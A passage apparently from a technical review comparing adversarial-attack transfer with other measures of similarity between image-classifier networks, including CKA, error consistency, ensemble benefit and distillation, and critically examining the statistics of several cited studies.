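| Fine-tuned | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Pruned (some weights removed) | 28 | 28 | 21 | 28 |
| Quantised (weights stored less precisely) | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Adversarially trained | 14 | 14 | 12 | 14 |
| Adapted to a new task | 14 | 14 | not applicable | 14 |
| Distilled | 14 | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| Unrelated | 72 | 0 | 0 | 51 |

The boundary test correctly classified 193 of the 198 pairs (97%). All five errors involved distilled networks, whose boundaries differed substantially from the source's, which is consistent with the small inheritance that Ojha and colleagues found. A network adapted to a new task has different classes from its source, so Tang and colleagues adapted the source to the same task before comparing the two. ModelDiff identified every related pair, but it also wrongly identified 71% of the unrelated pairs as related.

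The comparison between methods is not entirely fair. Tang and colleagues set their own method's threshold using 24 other networks but gave every rival method a threshold of 0.5. A stricter threshold might have prevented many of ModelDiff's false alarms. They also built Lukas and colleagues' fingerprint from three copies and two independent networks, whereas the original used 18 of each. No false alarms in 72 pairs is a good result, but it is compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate of about 4%.

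These tests also measure something narrower than SAT does. They discard whatever independent networks have in common, which is much of what makes two separately trained networks similar. Two such networks could classify almost every image alike and still get a low score, which is correct for a test of descent but would be wrong for a general measure of similarity.

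## How transfer compares with other measures of similarity

Two networks can be alike in the answers they give, the inputs they get wrong, their internal activations or where their decision boundaries lie. Networks that are alike in one of these ways are often alike in the others, but there are clear exceptions. If transfer and another measure give different results for a pair of networks, both results may be correct.

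### The same answers from different activations

If two networks give the same answer to every possible input, they make the same errors and have the same decision boundaries. But researchers can compare answers only on a limited set of inputs, and networks that agree on those inputs may have different boundaries elsewhere.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that two networks can give the same answers everywhere even though their internal activations differ, because the next layer's weights can cancel out a change in the activations. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons whose activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Multiplying one neuron's activations by ten and dividing the weights applied to them by ten gives a second network with exactly the same answers, so every attack on the pixels transfers perfectly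 between the two. But their centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the activations, falls from 1 to about 0.20.

Jones's two imaginary cat networks are an example of the opposite. One relies on ears and the other on tails, so a change to the ears would affect only the first, even though their CKA is high on ordinary photographs.

### Agreement on errors

Two accurate networks agree on most images simply because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called error consistency. It records only whether each network was right, regardless of which wrong label it gave. If the networks are right on shares p₁ and p₂ of the images and their errors are independent, they should agree on a share of

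c_exp = p₁·p₂ + (1 − p₁)·(1 − p₂)

Let c_obs be the share of images on which both were in fact right or both wrong. Error consistency is then

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 0 means the networks agree no more often than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same images. Suppose two networks are each right on 95% of 1,000 images and share 25 of their 50 errors. They agree on 95% of the images, compared with 90.5% expected by chance, so κ is 0.47. If both networks were right on only 60% of the images, the same 95% agreement would give a κ of 0.90.

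Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks with human observers on line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. In all three tests, the networks were more consistent with each other than people were with each other, regardless of architecture. Consistency between networks and people was close to zero on the line drawings and the mixed pictures.

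SAT, the similarity score calculated from transfer rates in both directions, splits convolutional networks into several clusters, so attacks may reveal differences that errors on unattacked images do not. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different networks and images.

Geirhos and colleagues treat consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for two systems to share a strategy. They give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two algorithms that always produce the same sorted list by different steps.

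Error consistency (κ) corrects for chance agreement but not for a gap in accuracy. Somepalli and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 with 95.3% accuracy and a ViT with 75.5%. For that pair, κ can't exceed 0.26, even if the ViT makes every error that the ResNet-18 makes. Error consistency also can't replace the transfer rate on attacked images. If an attack fools its source every time, the expected and observed agreement are equal, so κ is 0 for any transfer rate below 100% and undefined at 100%.

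### Comparing activations with CKA

To calculate CKA, researchers run the same images through two networks and record the activations of one layer in each. Let X and Y be the resulting tables, with one row per image and one column per neuron, after subtracting each column's average. The usual, linear version of CKA is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The same number comes from listing how similar each network's activations are for every pair of images, and then comparing the two lists. CKA is therefore high when both networks treat the same images as alike. It runs from 0 to 1, and the two layers can have different numbers of neurons.

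Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by the same number leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some more than others lowers it, as in the example with 100 neurons. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately. They proved that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear change can't distinguish layers that have at least as many neurons as there are images, provided the activations are not redundant. They also found that the directions in which activations vary most are similar across networks trained from different starting points, so relative size seems to carry information.

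Comparisons between architectures need more care. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compares recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on three tasks, and finds that CKA scores group them by architecture. A low CKA score between two architectures may therefore partly reflect how each arranges its activations, even if both have learned to do much the same thing.

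### Attacks on activations

Whether attacks on activations transfer is a stricter test than CKA of whether two networks arrange their activations alike. If one network's activations are a rotated copy of another's and both give the same answers, their CKA is 1 and pixel attacks transfer perfectly between them. But Gupta and colleagues proved that attacks on the activations rarely transfer between such networks. For a random rotation of 512 activations, the chance that the best attack on the first network has even 20% as much effect, in either direction, on the second is less than 1 in 10,000.

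Gupta and colleagues' ten ResNet-18s behaved much as this theory predicts. They attacked one, three, five or seven networks at once, changing either the pixels or the activations of one of four layers. A larger budget made the attacks stronger on the source networks but did not improve transfer, and attacking more networks at once seemed to make no difference. Changes to the first layer's activations sometimes transferred, possibly because the networks have not diverged much by that layer.

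The budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1 per value. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget was about four times the usual 16/255, which is enough to draw visible parts of another object. Some pixel attacks could then have transferred because they added content that any accurate network would recognise. The theory is also simplified, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, because real networks differ by more than a rotation. It still proves that two networks can have perfect transfer of pixel attacks and a perfect CKA without having interchangeable activations.

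### Does CKA predict transfer?

In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) tested whether networks with similar activations are more likely to share adversarial examples. They used 20 convolutional networks from a public library: AlexNet, SqueezeNet, MNASNet, six VGGs, four ResNets, three DenseNets and four RegNets.

The average CKA between two networks was 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The least similar pair, VGG-11 with batch normalisation and DenseNet-201, scored 0.32, and the most similar, SqueezeNet and MNASNet, scored 0.57. Each score is the average over all pairs of layers from the two networks, including first layers with last ones. Averaging hides a lot of variation, since individual pairs of layers scored from 0.02 to 0.99. Klause and Bunzel therefore also calculated a version limited to layers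 at similar depths, which ranged from 0.40 to 0.75.

They then ran nine attacks, some in both targeted and untargeted versions. The table gives the average success rates on networks other than the source.

| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46% | 75% |
| FGSM | 64% | 83% |
| Auto Conjugate Gradient | 89% | 89% |
| Carlini and Wagner, fewest changed pixels | 92% | 93% |
| Carlini and Wagner, shortest change | 93% | 93% |
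| DeepFool | 92% | not tested |
| Spatial Transformation | 94% | not tested |
| Square Attack | not tested | 94% |
| Boundary Attack | not tested | 94% |

These rates are strange because most are higher than the 87% that the attacks averaged on their own source networks. DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attacks look for the smallest change that fools the source, so that change should often be too small to fool another network. Klause and Bunzel also report that untargeted PGD succeeded between 75% and 92% of the time depending on the target, which can't be true if the average was 46%. They don't explain any of this, so their results are weak evidence about ordinary transfer.

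For each source network and attack, Klause and Bunzel calculated four kinds of correlation between similarity and transfer. No attack had a consistent correlation across all the networks. AlexNet, the VGGs and the DenseNets showed signs of a relationship, but the ResNets and RegNets showed none. Some of the strongest correlations were for PGD and FGSM attacks made on AlexNet, where the transfer rates differed by only seven percentage points. They also used absolute values, so a strong correlation could mean that attacks transferred *less* well to similar networks. Limiting CKA to layers at similar depths made no significant difference.

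A decision tree seemed to do much better. Klause and Bunzel gave it the similarity score and the number of layers in each network, trained it on 80% of the results, and tested it on the rest. The table shows how often its prediction was within one percentage point of the actual rate for targeted attacks, and how much lower its squared error was than the error from always predicting the average.

| Targeted attacks | Within one point | Reduction in squared error |
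|---|---|---|
| Black-box (using only the network's outputs) | 96% | 99% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 91% | 98% |
| FGSM | 28% | 69% |
| PGD and FGSM together | 4% | −6% |
| All | 8% | −2% |

Klause and Bunzel conclude that similarity can predict transfer for black-box and Carlini and Wagner attacks, though they found no pattern in the tree that explained why. The tree's accuracy may come from how they split the data. The unrounded figure for the 91% is 91.45%, which fits 139 correct predictions out of 152. That is a fifth of the results for two attacks on 380 ordered pairs, so they seem to have pooled the two Carlini and Wagner attacks before splitting the results at random. For most test cases, the training data would then have contained the same pair of networks under the other attack, probably with a similar transfer rate. The similarity score and the two layer counts nearly identify a pair,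 so the tree could have predicted these cases from the matching training results. Testing on networks absent from the training data would show whether this explains the accuracy, and a tree given only the layer counts would show whether CKA adds anything.

Size was a better guide to transfer. Larger and more complex targets were easier to fool, with average rates rising from 79% for ResNet-18 to 87% for ResNet-152, and from 68% for SqueezeNet to 87% for the largest RegNet. Small networks were usually the better sources. AlexNet's examples transferred best under 8 of the 14 attack settings, and the largest RegNet's transferred worst under 8. Demontis and colleagues also found that simpler versions of a model made better sources. Size could hide a real link between CKA and transfer. CKA fell as the difference in layer counts grew, so attacks from a small network on a large one would transfer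 well despite a low CKA.

In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (November 2025), Cox and Bunzel proposed using CKA to choose the source networks for security tests. Nobody can test a network against every possible source, so they recommend using at least three, and preferably five or more. Some should have a high CKA to the tested network (about 0.55 or more) and others a low one (about 0.35 or less), in the hope that the two groups have different weaknesses. The proposal relies on the earlier study and includes no new experiments. Its thresholds are close to the highest and lowest values in that study, 0.57 and 0.32, so many networks would have few or no suitable sources. Testing with varied sources is sensible, but there is no evidence yet that choosing them by CKA works better than choosing networks of different designs and sizes.

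### SAT and the benefit of combining networks

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a ground truth for similarity, so they tested SAT indirectly. An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, which helps most when its members make different mistakes. If SAT measures similarity in a useful sense, networks with low scores should therefore make better ensembles. They measured the benefit as the error reduction rate:

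error reduction = 1 − (ensemble's error rate) / (average error rate of its members)

Across all 2,346 pairs of the 69 networks that Hwang and colleagues tested, SAT had a correlation of −0.32 with error reduction. More similar pairs therefore tended to reduce error less, as expected. They call this correlation strong, which overstates it. Its square is about 0.10, so SAT accounts for about a tenth of the variation in error reduction between pairs. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, the less similar of two randomly chosen pairs makes the better ensemble only about 60% of the time.

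The reported p-value of nearly zero was also calculated as if the pairs were independent, although each network appears in 68 of them. If the pairs were only as informative as 69 independent observations, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.52 to −0.09. The correlation is probably real, but too weak to predict how well a particular pair will combine.

The clusters based on SAT give a more practical test. The table shows the average error reduction for ensembles of different sizes.

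| Networks combined | All from one cluster | All from different clusters | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.13% | 7.84% | 7.78% |
| 3 | 10.17% | 11.20% | 11.11% |
| 4 | 11.70% | 13.00% | 12.90% |
| 5 | 12.58% | 14.11% | 14.01% |

Choosing networks from different clusters beat random choice every time, but by no more than 0.1 points. For two networks that each err on 20% of images, a 0.1-point gain lowers the ensemble's error rate by about 0.01 percentage points. Choosing every network from one cluster was worse than random choice by up to 1.5 points. SAT is therefore more useful for identifying redundant networks than for finding unusually good combinations, partly because a random choice from ten clusters is already fairly diverse.

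SAT compared well with the alternatives that Hwang and colleagues tried. When they clustered the networks by how well their predictions agreed on planes between images, as Somepalli and colleagues had proposed, an ensemble of five networks from one cluster reduced errors by 13.74%. With clusters based on a list of design components, the reduction was 14.37%, slightly better than random choice. Only SAT's clusters grouped networks that gained little from being combined. Ensembles of different designs also did better than ensembles of one design with different training regimes, which supports the survey's finding that design matters more than training.

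This comparison omits the obvious alternative, error consistency on ordinary images. An ensemble's benefit depends directly on how its members' errors overlap, so error consistency might predict that benefit better than SAT does, and it requires no attacks. Hwang and colleagues argue that measures based on predictions become uninformative when networks are nearly perfect, but their networks misclassified about a fifth of the images.

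### Distillation and stability

Hwang and colleagues also tested whether SAT predicts which teacher is best for distillation. They trained 25 small vision transformers, each to imitate a different teacher, and compared the students' performance with the similarity between teacher and student.

| Teachers | Correlation of similarity with student performance | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 | −0.32 | 0.12 |
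| Transformers | +0.70 | 0.078 |
| Other designs | −0.51 | 0.030 |

Similar teachers seemed to help if they were transformers and hurt otherwise. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a similar teacher is easier to follow, whereas a very different one keeps the student from fitting the training data too closely. That would help explain why earlier studies disagreed about which kind of teacher is better. But judging by the p-values, the study included only about 7 transformer teachers and 18 others, and only one of the three correlations is significant at the usual 0.05 level. Until someone tests the explanation on new networks, a SAT score is not a reliable way to choose a teacher.

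The evidence for SAT's stability is stronger. When both methods used about the same amount of computation to compare ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, the standard deviation between samples was 1.54 percentage points for agreement on 100 planes and 0.77 for SAT's transfer rate. SAT also varied less at two smaller sample sizes. Using 500 planes, as Somepalli and colleagues did, might reduce the variation in agreement to SAT's level but would take about five times as much computation.

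A score can be stable without being informative, since one that gave every pair the same number would be perfectly stable. Its variation has to be small compared with the differences between pairs, but the test covered only one pair. The method of Tramèr and colleagues, which measures distances to the boundary, often failed to converge on these networks and gave very small differences. Hwang and colleagues could include it only in a comparison of eight networks, where only SAT had a strong relationship to ensemble performance.

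### Does transfer predict learning on a new task?

People often train a network on one task and then adapt it to another, for example by fitting a new final layer. In *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked whether adversarial transfer predicts how well this adaptation works, which they call knowledge transferability.

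Their first measure, α₁, compares how far two attacks of the same size move the output of a network f₂:

α₁(f₁→f₂) = average of (change in f₂'s output under the attack on f₁) / (change in f₂'s output under the attack on f₂)

This measure is similar to the normalised transfer rate, but it uses the size of the change in output instead of counting mistakes. A second measure, α₂, captures whether the two networks' outputs change direction in a matching way from one input to the next.

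An example from the paper shows why size alone is not enough. One function is x², and the other is x² for positive x but −x² for negative x, with inputs between −1 and 1. Moving x away from zero changes both outputs the most, so every attack transfers perfectly and α₁ is 1. But when x is negative, that move raises one output and lowers the other, and α₂ is 0. No rescaling and shifting can turn one function into the other, so a new final layer could not adapt one to the other's task.

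Liang and colleagues prove a link in both directions between adversarial and knowledge transfer for small attacks and smooth networks. If two networks respond alike to attacks, a linear adjustment can bring their gradients close, and then their outputs too. But the proof uses a series of mutually perpendicular attacks, while α₁ and α₂ use only the strongest one.

For the main experiment, they trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and adapted each to STL-10, another set of photographs. They also trained a ResNet-18 directly on STL-10, used it to generate PGD adversarial examples, and tested those examples on the five networks. The last column shows the results of repeating the test with a smaller perturbation budget.

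| Network | Accuracy after adapting | α₁, main test | α₁, budget 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.3% | 0.346 | 0.099 |
| LeNet | 45.7% | 0.324 | 0.211 |
| AlexNet | 55.1% | 0.337 | 0.120 |
| ResNet-18 | 76.6% | 0.538 | 0.274 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.9% | 0.614 | 0.195 |

The correlation between α₁ and the loss after adapting was −0.51 in the main test. It was −0.40 to −0.49 in tests that used smaller budgets, an attack called MI, or a limit on the perturbation's overall length. The negative sign is expected because a lower loss is better. However, most of the pattern comes from the two ResNets, which belong to the same family as the attacked network and are also the best of the five. Among the other three, the fully connected network had the highest α₁ in the main test but adapted worst. With a budget of 2/255, LeNet had a higher α₁ than ResNet-50, although its accuracy after adapting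 was 32 points lower.

In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues used the same design throughout, training ResNet-18s on different mixtures of animals and vehicles and then adapting them to a vehicles-only task. As the mixture came closer to the new task, accuracy rose from 45% to 82%, but α₁ rose only from 0.31 to 0.36. The reported correlation between α₁ and the loss was −0.06, so this test gives little support for using α₁ to choose a network.

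They also adapted four language models to IMDB film reviews. The models had been trained on film reviews, Yelp reviews, news articles and fake news. Accuracy decreased in that order, and so did the α₁ values for attacks from the IMDB model, from 0.743 to 0.028. One could guess this order from the subjects of the texts alone, so the result doesn't establish that attacks add useful information.
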